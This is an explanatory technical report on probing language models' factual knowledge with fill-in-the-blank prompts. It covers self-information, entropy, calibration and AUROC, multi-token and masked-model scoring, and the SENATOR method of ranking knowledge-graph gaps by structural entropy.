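# Finding gaps in a language model's factual knowledge from its confidence in fill-in-the-blank facts

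## What does filling in a blank show about a model's knowledge?

Knowledge probing measures which facts a language model has learned from its training text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could fill a given context. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Researchers take a fact from a database, write it as a sentence with one entity missing, and check the probability the model gives the missing entity. A low probability suggests that the model may not have learned the fact. Some methods repeat this over large databases to find which facts a model lacks and choose what to teach it next. Their usefulness depends on how closely these probabilities reflect what the model has learned.

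### Triples, templates and blanks

These databases are knowledge graphs, which store facts as named links between entities. Safavi and Koutra (2021) define a knowledge graph in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* as a set of entities, a set of relation types and a set of triples. A triple is a single fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence). In a diagram of the graph, each entity is a dot and each triple is an arrow from subject to object. The best-known public example is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that volunteers build and edit. Knowledge graphs are precise and easy to query, but they take a lot of human work to maintain and are often highly incomplete. A triple's recorded object is the object listed for it in the graph.

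A template turns a relation's triples into sentences using a fixed wording with two slots, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". Filling the first slot with Dante and leaving the second empty gives the cloze prompt "Dante was born in ___". (Safavi and Koutra trace the cloze protocol to work by Taylor in 1953.) The same template works for every triple of its relation, so a few dozen handwritten templates can produce tens of thousands of prompts.

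A causal model, such as those in the GPT family, fills the blank by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary) from the text before it. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, uses the text on both sides of the blank. Both kinds of model compute a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. For a one-token object *o*, the result is P(*o* | *s*, *r*), the probability of the object given the subject *s* and the relation *r*. Names with several tokens need further calculation. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

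### Self-information and entropy

Probabilities for rare names can be tiny, and it is often handier to work with their logarithms. The self-information of an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits:

I = −log₂ P(*o* | *s*, *r*)

| Probability of the object | Self-information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 2 bits |
| 0.1 | about 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | about 6.6 bits |
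| 0.001 | about 10 bits |

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to cloze prompts in *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs* and treat the result as a measure of how uncertain the model is about a triple.

The logarithm changes the spacing between probabilities but adds no information, since bits can be converted back into a probability. The drop from 0.01 to 0.001 is less than one percentage point, yet it is a change of 3.3 bits, the same as the drop from 1 to 0.1. An average in bits over many facts therefore depends heavily on the objects to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities.

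Entropy is the average self-information of all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, or −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Suppose a model divides its probability among four cities as 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their self-information is 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely cities would give 2 bits, the maximum for four answers, and a model certain of one city would give 0. We can calculate entropy without knowing which city is correct.

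### The LAMA probe

The practice took shape at Facebook AI Research with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether a language model could do some of the work of a knowledge graph without further training. Its test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), used four collections of facts. Later researchers mostly kept T-REx, a collection of 34,039 Wikidata facts in 41 relations, with one handwritten template per relation. The paper counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object.

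Each model ranked about 21,000 tokens, the vocabulary shared by all six tested models, from most to least probable. Precision at *k* is the share of facts for which the recorded object was among the first *k* tokens. BERT-large, the strongest model in the test, ranked the recorded object first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, in the top ten for around 60% and in the top hundred for around 80%. It ranked the object first for 74.5% of facts with one-to-one relations, such as capital-of, but for only 1.4% of dates of birth, which came from another of the four collections.

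LAMA accepted only single-token objects. Petroni and colleagues explained that generating longer names requires extra settings, such as how to correct for length, that would obscure what they were trying to measure. The probe also tested for one particular object per prompt, which doesn't suit relations like sharing a border, where several answers are right.

Petroni and colleagues described the scores as a lower bound on what the models knew, because a better template might have drawn out more. That is true of wording, but correct guesses inflate the scores. A rule that ignored the subject and always named the most common object for the relation would have scored 22.0% on T-REx, about two thirds of BERT-large's result. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that state the facts.

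Newer tests have replaced LAMA but kept its format. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) lists 44 datasets for factual probing. Since 2022, the LM-KBC challenges, which *REAP* (2026) describes as successors to this line of work, have allowed a prompt to have no correct object, one or many. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) instead gives the model a fixed list of candidate objects. The model scores one complete sentence per candidate, and the most probable sentence counts as its answer. This method works for both causal and masked models. *BEAR* also balances the answers, because 72% of the answers in LAMA's relation between places and continents were Antarctica. On this harder test, a small BERT model gets 18.1% right and Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, gets 62.2% (*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026).

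In the LAMA study, Petroni and colleagues found that the log probability BERT-large gave its top answer correlated strongly with whether that answer was right. A model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, therefore seemed to help predict its errors. This side result matters more for finding gaps in a model's knowledge than LAMA's headline scores.

### Why a right-or-wrong mark is not enough

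Accuracy does not distinguish a confident correct answer from a near-tie, as the sample outputs printed by Petroni and colleagues show. For "The native language of Mammootty is ___", BERT-large ranked Malayalam first with a log probability of −0.2. For "iPod Touch is produced by ___", it ranked Apple first with −1.6, just ahead of Nokia with −1.7. If these are natural logarithms, Malayalam had a probability of about 0.82, Apple 0.20 and Nokia 0.18. Malayalam and Apple both count as fully correct, although a slight change in the model could have put Nokia ahead of Apple. A near-tie can also count as a failure. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model listed Rome and Florence, both at −1.8, with Rome first. The recorded answer is Florence, so the model gets no credit under a rule that counts only the first answer.

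A probability threshold would sort some of these cases better, but somebody has to choose it. Self-information defers that choice. Florence scores 2.6 bits, Apple 2.3 and Malayalam 0.3, and a program can sort or add these values without first classifying each fact as known or unknown. Wei and colleagues want this because a network stores its knowledge implicitly, with no clear line between what it knows and what it doesn't. But the scale also has no natural point at which ignorance begins. A fact at 5 bits looks worse than one at 3, but those values alone don't establish whether the model would get either fact wrong.

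### What counts as a gap

A factual gap is a fact that the model fails to give correctly under any reasonable wording. A wording is reasonable if it keeps the meaning of the original question and does not give away the answer.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a single true-or-false mark is too crude because models are so sensitive to phrasing. They set a threshold ε above 0.5 and sort facts by the probability a model gives the correct answer under different wordings. A fact is prompt-agnostic if that probability exceeds ε for every wording, and unanswerable if it stays below ε for every wording. This report follows their definition and uses "factual gap" to mean an unanswerable fact. The remaining facts are prompt-sensitive, meaning the model can produce them, but only with some wordings.

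A gap is hard to establish because the model must fail on every wording of a fact. One successful wording rules out a gap, but even after many failures, an untried wording might have worked. In practice, a gap is therefore always relative to the wordings somebody tried. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes this limit in its definitions by separating the full set of ways to express a fact from the limited subset that testers have.

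Yin and colleagues showed how much wording matters by testing LLaMA2 7B on a set of Wikidata facts with several paraphrases each. With one wording picked at random, the model failed on about 66% of the facts. It failed on 45% when success on any available paraphrase was enough, and on 29% when an algorithm searched for the best prompt with the same meaning. Such a search could in principle plant the answer in the prompt, so Yin and colleagues also ran it on false facts. It got the model to produce 3.4% of them, about the same as ordinary paraphrases did, which suggests that most of the improvement came from real knowledge. More than half of the apparent gaps in the single-wording test were therefore facts that the model could give.

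Newer models show the same split on a larger scale. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They called a fact encoded if the model could usually supply the object after reading the article text preceding it, about 116 words on average. They called it known only if the model also usually answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first.

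Whether those unrecalled facts are gaps depends on whether a passage of the source article counts as a reasonable wording. If it does, these models have few gaps on this material but often fail to retrieve what they store. Calderon and colleagues recommend more or broader pretraining for facts that a model never stored, and better use of existing knowledge for facts it cannot retrieve. A short cloze prompt gives the model much less context than an article does, so a low probability may reflect either a missing fact or a failure to retrieve a stored one.

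### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can succeed or fail as a sign of error in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with confidence 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its exact values.

Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three models that all give these same answers but with different confidence.

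- Model A gives 0.8 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two are right.
- Model B gives 0.6 to all ten.
- Model C gives 0.99 to each of the six right answers and 0.95 to each of the four wrong ones.

| Model | Adaptive calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Adaptive calibration error measures only calibration. The calculation sorts answers by confidence, splits them into groups of equal size, and averages the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. With two groups of five, model A scores zero because 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, as are 40% of those with confidence 0.4. Model B also scores zero, because its ten answers all have confidence 0.6 and so form one group, in which 60%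 are correct. Model C is poorly calibrated, since its lower group has an average confidence of about 0.96 but only one correct answer in five.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, introduced this measure to repair an older one, expected calibration error, which cuts the confidence scale into intervals of equal width. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most answers crowd into one or two of those intervals and decide the result between them. Groups of equal size spread the answers out. (The original formula also averages over every possible answer, while Kissling and colleagues apply the measure to the top answer only.)

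The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so model B scores worse than model A even though both are perfectly calibrated. A model whose confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25 however often it is right, and Kissling and colleagues use that value as their baseline for uninformative confidence.

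AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, in a randomly drawn pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. For Model A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, which gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Model B has equal confidence in both answers in every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. Model C has higher confidence in the correct answer in every pair and scores 1.

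The gap between models B and C can be even wider. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical model with the opposite problem. Its AUROC is perfect, but its confidence never rises above 0.001, so anyone reading those numbers as probabilities would think the model was almost always wrong.

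Whether a model needs good ranking or good calibration depends on the job. Picking out the thousand facts that a model is most likely to get wrong takes only a good ranking, so model C would be ideal. Ranking by probability or by bits picks the same facts, because taking the negative logarithm only reverses the order. Estimating how many of those thousand facts the model gets wrong takes calibration, and model C's probabilities would be badly misleading. Wei and colleagues' method also needs more than a ranking, because it adds up self-information over all the triples that include an entity, and the sum depends on the actual values.

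## How is the score calculated, and whose answer does it describe?

The formula for self-information takes one probability for the whole object. A model outputs that probability directly only if the object is a single token, and many names are longer. Among the 194 country names that Wiland and colleagues checked, one version of BERT splits 32% into several tokens, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, splits 88%. To score these names, the tester has to combine several probabilities, and the score depends on the method used.

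### From a triple to a number of bits

For example, the cloze prompt "The standard drug for hypothyroidism is ___" tests the triple (hypothyroidism, standard-drug, levothyroxine). For a causal model, the calculation has four steps.

1. Split the object into tokens. Suppose levothyroxine becomes "lev", "oth", "yro", "x" and "ine".
2. Read the probability of "lev" as the next token after the prompt.
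3. Add "lev" to the prompt and read the probability of "oth". Continue until every token has a probability given all the text before it.
4. Multiply the five probabilities and take the negative base-2 logarithm.

The tester supplies each correct token of the name and looks up the probability the model assigns to it, even where the model would have generated a different one. Adding up the self-information of the five tokens gives the same result as step 4, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

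The table below uses invented probabilities. It compares the drug with Oslo, a one-token answer to "The capital of Norway is ___".

| Case | Token probabilities | Probability of the name | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Levothyroxine, even | 0.8 for each of five tokens | 0.33 | 1.61 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Oslo, less certain | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
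| Levothyroxine, unlikely start | 0.05, then 0.95 for each of four tokens | 0.04 | 4.62 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the top two rows, every correct token has a probability of 0.8, but the drug scores five times as many bits as the city because its name has five times as many tokens. The arithmetic is sound, because each extra token is another point where the model could produce a different name. After "lev", for example, it could continue to levofloxacin, an antibiotic, or levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug. But a program that sorts facts by their total will tend to put long names near the top of its list of suspected gaps.

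Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this effect but creates another. In the bottom row, the model almost never starts the drug's name, but once it has the first token, it gives each of the other four a high probability. Those four tokens pull the average down to 0.92 bits, below the 1 bit for Oslo. The average would therefore rank the drug as better known than the city, although the model is about twelve times as likely to give the city.

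Wiland and colleagues describe the same problem with "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir" ("##" marks a token that continues a word). The later tokens are so predictable that the word's average score can be higher than that of a plausible one-token word such as "gift". Averages tended to give lower accuracy than totals on BEAR, and Wiland and colleagues recommend totals.

Averaging does better on some other tasks. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tested both methods on multiple-choice questions with the largest GPT-3 model. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a short passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy school science questions. They suggest one possible explanation: models give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so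 a long answer's total probability ends up lower than it should be.

The total is better for finding factual gaps because only the total is the self-information of the answer. It is biased against long names, and the easiest way to limit this bias is to compare names of the same kind, such as drug names with other drug names. Wei and colleagues state their formula for a whole object and give no rule for objects of several tokens. Their medical knowledge graph has entities such as "thyroid gland mucoepidermoid carcinoma", so the choice of rule could noticeably change which facts look like gaps.

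### Scoring the object or the whole sentence

A tester can also add up the log probabilities of every token in the completed sentence, including the subject and the words of the template. For a causal model with the object at the end, this hardly affects a comparison between candidates, because "The capital of Norway is" has the same probability whichever city follows and adds the same amount to each total. The only other added token is the closing full stop, whose probability can vary with the city.

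The position of the blank matters much more. One BEAR template for the relation between a capital and its country is "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", which puts the object, the country, first. A causal model computes the probability of each word only from the words before it, so the probability of "Norway" would be the same whether the sentence ended in "Oslo" or any other city. The object's score would therefore carry no information about the fact.

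Scoring the whole sentence solves this. Suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of a sentence and "Norway" only 0.0002. At the end of the sentence, it gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.0001 if the country was Germany and 0.5 if it was Norway. If the words in between are equally likely in both cases, the sentence about Norway is a thousand times as probable, even though "Germany" was five times as likely as the first word.

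A blank in mid-sentence causes a milder version of the problem. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) gives the example "Tiger Woods is ___ years old". A masked model's input includes "years old", which shows that the blank needs a number. A causal model's input stops at "Tiger Woods is", after which "a" or "the" is at least as natural, so the correct age gets a low probability even if the model has learned it.

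Whole-sentence totals only work for comparing candidates within one sentence, because they also include the improbability of the subject and the template. A rare subject raises the number of bits whether or not the model knows the fact. To compare different facts, the tester has to remove the effect of the subject and template, either by subtracting the score of the shared text or by rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to one.

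### Pseudo-log-likelihood in masked models

Masked models have no direct equivalent of the left-to-right product. As *Transparency at the Source* (2023) points out, the probability of a sentence cannot be broken down into the probabilities of its masked tokens. Testers use a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. They mask the first token, read the log probability of the correct token with all the others visible, restore it, and move on to the next. The score is the sum:

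PLL = Σ log P(token *i* | all other tokens)

*Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) used pseudo-log-likelihood scores to choose between candidate outputs of speech recognition and translation systems, and found that they could match or beat scores from large causal models. They are called "pseudo" because they are not the logarithms of true sentence probabilities.

The original version gives words too high a score when the model splits them into pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, also use "souvenir" to explain this. When the model predicts "so", its input already includes "##uven" and "##ir", which leave few alternatives. If each piece had a probability of 0.9 given the other two, their product would be 0.73, even if the rest of the sentence made "souvenir" very unlikely.

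Kauf and Ivanova's correction masks the target token together with all later tokens of the same word. For "souvenir", the model predicts "so" from the rest of the sentence, then "##uven" from the rest of the sentence plus "so", and so on. They tested this on short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". Longer sentences should on average be less probable, but the original scores showed the opposite pattern. The corrected scores showed the expected pattern and agreed much better with those of GPT-2, a causal model.

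BEAR uses the corrected version. When Wiland and colleagues compared the two versions on BEAR, the correction made a large difference to averages but no significant difference to totals. The correction works only within words. In a name like Bandar Seri Begawan, the capital of Brunei, the model still has "Begawan" as context when it predicts "Bandar", so names of several words can still score too high.

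Masking every token takes one run of the model per token, and BERT needed four times as long as a GPT-2 model of similar size to complete BEAR. Masking only the object would take fewer runs, but Wiland and colleagues found that it significantly reduced accuracy. This is probably because the right object also makes the other words in the sentence easier to predict, and an object-only score leaves out this evidence.

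Kissling and colleagues compared totals and averages, taken over either the whole sentence or the object alone. When they weighted accuracy and calibration equally, the whole-sentence total gave the best results for both causal and masked models. They still found masked models much worse calibrated than causal models of similar accuracy, and think the main reason is that masked models don't provide a true sentence probability.

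### Open vocabulary or closed answer set

With an open vocabulary, the object competes for probability with every other possible continuation, including wrong answers and many phrases that don't start with an answer. After "The capital of Uganda is", a model might continue with "the city of Kampala" or "located on Lake Victoria", and both openings take probability away from "Kampala". Holtzman and colleagues note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get a high probability too. An open-vocabulary score therefore depends partly on how likely the model is to produce a bare name at that point.

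A closed answer set, such as BEAR's list of candidates, removes these competitors. Each question's list contains the correct object and the objects of other facts with the same relation. The softmax function turns the candidates' sentence scores into probabilities.

Wiland and colleagues illustrate the ranking with four candidates for the capital of Uganda. The table converts their scores into probabilities and bits, assuming the scores use natural logarithms. The last column repeats the calculation without Bandar Seri Begawan.

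| Candidate | Sentence score | Probability | Self-information | Probability with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 0.65 | 0.6 bits | 0.88 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 0.26 | 1.9 bits | – |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 0.07 | 3.8 bits | 0.10 |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 0.02 | 5.8 bits | 0.02 |

Deleting one wrong candidate cuts Kampala's self-information from 0.6 to 0.2 bits, although the model hasn't changed. For a causal model, the closed-set probability is the probability of a candidate given that one of the listed candidates completes the sentence. Almost any fact therefore looks well known when the alternatives are implausible. A closed set also doesn't show whether the model would have preferred an answer that isn't on the list.

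The score also depends on the length of the list. A model with no preference among *K* candidates gives each a probability of 1/*K*, so its score is log₂ *K* bits. This is 2.3 bits for five candidates, 4.6 for 25 and 5.9 for 60, and BEAR has lists of all these sizes. A model that knows nothing about two relations can therefore score more than twice as high on one as on the other. Wiland and colleagues correct for this in a separate uncertainty score, which divides the entropy of the candidates' probabilities by its maximum, log₂ *K*. This second score runs from 0, when one candidate has all the probability, to 1, when all are equal. For the four capitals above, it is 0.64.

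Averaging per token sharply lowers confidence in a closed set. If each of the four sentences had eight tokens, averaging would divide all the scores by eight and shrink the differences between them. Kampala would still come first, but its probability would fall from 0.65 to 0.30, just above the 0.25 of a blind guess. Kissling and colleagues saw this with OPT-1.3B, a small causal model, whose confidence never rose above 0.5 when they averaged over whole sentences.

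### Several names for one entity

Language models assign probabilities to strings of text, not to the entities that knowledge graphs store. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so each name takes probability from the other. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, GPT-3 is asked which nation in North America has the most people, and it ranks "USA" above "Canada". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", the model ranks "Canada" first, because hardly anyone writes the other name that way.

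The obvious repair is to add up the probabilities of all names for the entity before taking the logarithm:

I = −log₂ Σ P(name | *s*, *r*)

Suppose a model gives "Canada" 0.35, "USA" 0.30 and "United States" 0.25. If "USA" is the only accepted name, the recorded object scores 1.7 bits and the model's top answer is Canada, which is wrong. Adding the two names together gives the United States 0.55, or 0.9 bits, and makes it the top answer. The order of operations matters, because adding the two names' bits instead would give 3.7 and make the entity look less likely than either of its names. (Several different entities that are all correct, such as the countries bordering Germany, raise a separate problem.)

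Adding the probabilities of an answer's different names gives too high a total when one name begins with another. The token-by-token product for "United States" is the probability that the text starts with those words, which already includes every case where it continues with "of America". Adding the probability of "United States of America" would count those cases twice. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore assume in their analysis that no listed answer is the beginning of another. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving out the longer name or by requiring an end mark after each name.

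A bigger obstacle is that the full list of names is rarely known, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out. A partial list still helps, but it favours well-documented entities, whose alternative names are already recorded. An obscure disease with only one recorded name may then look less familiar to the model than it is.

Even without a full list of names for each answer, Wiegreffe and colleagues show how to tell when the missing names cannot change the top answer. Their example asks what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other text. If the whole 0.10 belonged to other names for a puddle, "puddle" would still reach only 0.45. In general, missing names cannot change the top answer if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two. The leftover probability also limits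 the error in self-information. Counting all its names, the whirlpool bath has a probability between 0.55 and 0.65, so its self-information is between 0.6 and 0.9 bits.

These limits are tight when the leftover is small. Wiegreffe and colleagues reduced the leftover by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. With two examples and models trained to follow instructions, missing names could have changed at most 5% of predictions. But in fact probing, listing the options turns a test of recall into a test of recognition, and it also lowered accuracy for some models without instruction training.

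Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different remedy that needs no list of names. They divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", so that a rare name isn't penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%. The ratio can exceed one, so it is not a probability and its negative logarithm is not self-information. It can rank answers but cannot replace P in Wei and colleagues' formula.

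Limiting the model to a closed set of answers doesn't solve the problem of one entity having several names. If the only choices are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", "U.S. of A." scores lower because it is a rare name. The tester would have to score a separate sentence for each name, then add the probabilities for names of the same entity.

### The recorded object and the top answer

All these choices affect how the tester calculates a probability. They don't determine which answer the probability belongs to, and it is easy to confuse two quantities that differ in this respect.

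The self-information of the recorded object scores the model's prediction on a continuous scale, treating the knowledge graph's answer as correct. The model's confidence in its top answer can be calculated without knowing the recorded answer, because it depends only on the answer the model ranks highest. For a one-token answer, this confidence is the largest probability the model assigns to any token in its vocabulary. For longer names, the tester can score a list of candidates, as in BEAR, or have the model generate an answer and multiply its token probabilities.

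Wei and colleagues describe the score as the model's uncertainty about the triple, but their formula uses the recorded object. If a model is almost certain of a wrong answer, it has very little uncertainty in the ordinary sense, yet the recorded object gets a high number of bits. Wei and colleagues also say their method does not rely on existing labelled data. It needs no exam questions, but it does use the answer in each of the graph's triples as a label.

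The two quantities do constrain each other when they come from the same set of probabilities. If the recorded object scores less than 1 bit, its probability is above 0.5, so no other answer can be more probable and the model's top answer is correct. Above 1 bit, the top answer may be right or wrong. In closed-set results that Wiland and colleagues report for Llama 2 13B, Apple has a probability of 0.34 as the developer of iOS, a score of only 1.6 bits, but the model's top answer is Google, at 0.42. A correct top answer can also score well above 1.6 bits if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of words.

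### Misconception and ignorance

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is ___" and the model gives the recorded object, Canberra, a probability of 0.05. That probability corresponds to 4.3 bits, however the model distributes the other 0.95. For example, one invented model gives Sydney 0.90 and five other cities 0.01 each, while another gives Sydney 0.10 and 17 other cities 0.05 each.

| | Misconception | Ignorance |
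|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Self-information of Canberra | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Top answer | Sydney | Sydney |
| Confidence in the top answer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.7 bits | 4.2 bits |

A misconception is a strong preference for a wrong answer, while ignorance is the lack of any strong preference. Self-information is the same for both models. Confidence and entropy clearly distinguish them, but neither shows that the model with the misconception is wrong. A search based on confidence alone would miss that model's error, because an answer with a probability of 0.90 looks like knowledge.

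Real models produce similar pairs. Llama 2 13B assigns a probability of 0.08 to Duke University as the place where the basketball player Gary Trent Jr. studied, and 0.08 to County Clare as the historic county of Quin, a village in Ireland. Both recorded objects score between 3.6 and 3.7 bits. For Trent, the model gives 0.79 to the University of Washington, which is close to a misconception. For Quin, its top answer is Cornwall at 0.29, and the rest of the probability is spread over many other counties. Wiland and colleagues' uncertainty score is 0.26 for Trent and 0.66 for Quin.

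A tester can learn more from both numbers than from either alone. When self-information is high, high confidence suggests a misconception, while low confidence suggests ignorance. The difference could matter for repair, since correcting a misconception means removing a wrong answer as well as adding the right one.

Some apparent misconceptions come from the question or the answer key. When asked which country Ronaldo represents, Llama 2 13B gives Portugal a probability of 0.95 and Brazil, the recorded answer, 0.03, or 4.9 bits. The Wikidata entry is about the Brazilian striker Ronaldo, while the model's answer fits Cristiano Ronaldo. Wikidata can also be wrong. When Wiland and colleagues checked 100 facts from the larger version of BEAR against other sources, they could confirm 96. Such errors are likely to be among the facts with the highest scores, because a model that has learned the true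 answer will give the false one very little probability.

Probability spread thinly over many answers can also mislead. For "Rodmarton is a ___", Adolphs and colleagues found that BERT-large's top answers were "farmer" with 3.9% and "businessman" with 2.5%. Rodmarton is an English village, so the correct answer, "village", scored more than 5.3 bits, and the model appeared to have no knowledge of the place. They then put an unrelated example before the prompt, a sentence stating that a certain airport is an airport. "Town" rose to 16.9% and "village" to 14.7%, or 2.8 bits. "Village" reached 75.5% when the example was about another village, but that example contains the answer. The airport example doesn't, so at least part of the apparent gap came from a prompt that left unclear what kind of word belonged in the blank.

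## How are the scores used to find gaps across a knowledge graph?

A large knowledge graph can hold millions of triples, far more than anyone could usefully turn into training questions for one model. SENATOR (Structural Entropy-guided Knowledge Navigator) uses self-information to choose among them. Wei and colleagues released it in May 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted better synthetic training data, meaning examples written by a program rather than a person. In their view, good human-annotated data is running short, especially in specialised fields, and existing ways of generating data often produce redundant examples that don't address the gaps in a model's knowledge.

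They tested the method in medicine, using SPOKE, a graph that links diseases, genes, drugs, foods and other biomedical entities. The method has six steps.

1. Compute the self-information of the recorded object for each triple under consideration.
2. Treat that number as the weight of the edge between the two entities, and add up the weights of all the edges at each entity.
3. Compute structural entropy, which depends on how the total weight is shared among the entities.
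4. Search the graph for paths with a high reward. A path is a chain of triples in which each triple shares an entity with the next, such as a gene linked to a disease and the disease linked to a drug.
5. Turn each chosen path into question-answer pairs.
6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means continuing its training on them.

Wei and colleagues describe this as a route to continuous self-improvement, since the cycle can start again with the improved model.

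### Structural entropy

The second and third steps move from single facts to entities. Let *d* be the sum of the self-information of all the triples that include a given entity, as subject or as object. Adding up *d* over all the entities gives the volume of the graph, vol. Each triple has two ends, so vol is twice the total number of bits. An entity's share is *d*/vol, and structural entropy is the ordinary entropy of these shares:

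H = −Σ (*d*/vol) log₂ (*d*/vol)

Angsheng Li, a co-author of SENATOR, introduced structural entropy with Yicheng Pan in 2016. *A Survey of Structural Entropy* (2025) explains that the theory rests on a random walk, in which a walker moves from node to node, picking each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, the walker spends a fraction *d*/vol of the time at each node, and H is the average number of bits needed to report its location.

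The full theory also sorts nodes into groups, and groups into larger groups. The grouping with the lowest structural entropy gives the most concise description of the graph, and researchers use it to find communities in social networks or functional units in genomes. The lower the value, the clearer the hierarchy, and a high value means the graph is closer to random. SENATOR's formula is the simplest case, which has no groups and which the survey calls one-dimensional. Its weights come from a language model, so the walker is more likely to follow facts that the model gives a low probability.

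The formula ignores relation types. *Multi-Relational Structural Entropy* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard version to account for them. In SENATOR, the relation does affect each triple's score, but once the scores are summed, 4 bits from a disease's treatment count the same as 4 bits from one of its symptoms. Some relations produce high scores even for a well-informed model because many objects are correct, as with the links between foods and compounds in the SENATOR paper's sample path.

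### A graph with four nodes

Suppose a graph has four nodes and three triples, which link hypothyroidism to the gene TSHR, the drug levothyroxine and the symptom fatigue. The model assigns a probability of 1/16 to the gene and 1/4 to each of the other two objects, so the triples score 4, 2 and 2 bits.

| Entity | Total bits (*d*) | Share (*d*/vol) | −log₂ (*d*/vol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
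| TSHR | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Levothyroxine | 2 | 0.125 | 3 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 0.125 | 3 |

The volume is 16 bits. The shares equal the probabilities in the earlier four-city example, so the structural entropy is also 1.75 bits, out of a maximum of 2.

Multiplying every triple's score by the same factor, such as ten, also multiplies each *d* and vol by that factor, so the factor cancels out.

| Scores multiplied by | Probability of TSHR | Probability of each of the other two objects | Volume | Structural entropy |
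|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1.6 bits | 1.75 bits |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 16 bits | 1.75 bits |
| 10 | about one in a trillion | about one in a million | 160 bits | 1.75 bits |

A model in the first row gets all three facts right, since each scores less than 1 bit. A model in the last row would almost never produce any of them. Both have the same structural entropy, which measures how evenly uncertainty is shared among the entities, regardless of how much there is. The volume depends on the amount of uncertainty, but the formula divides by it.

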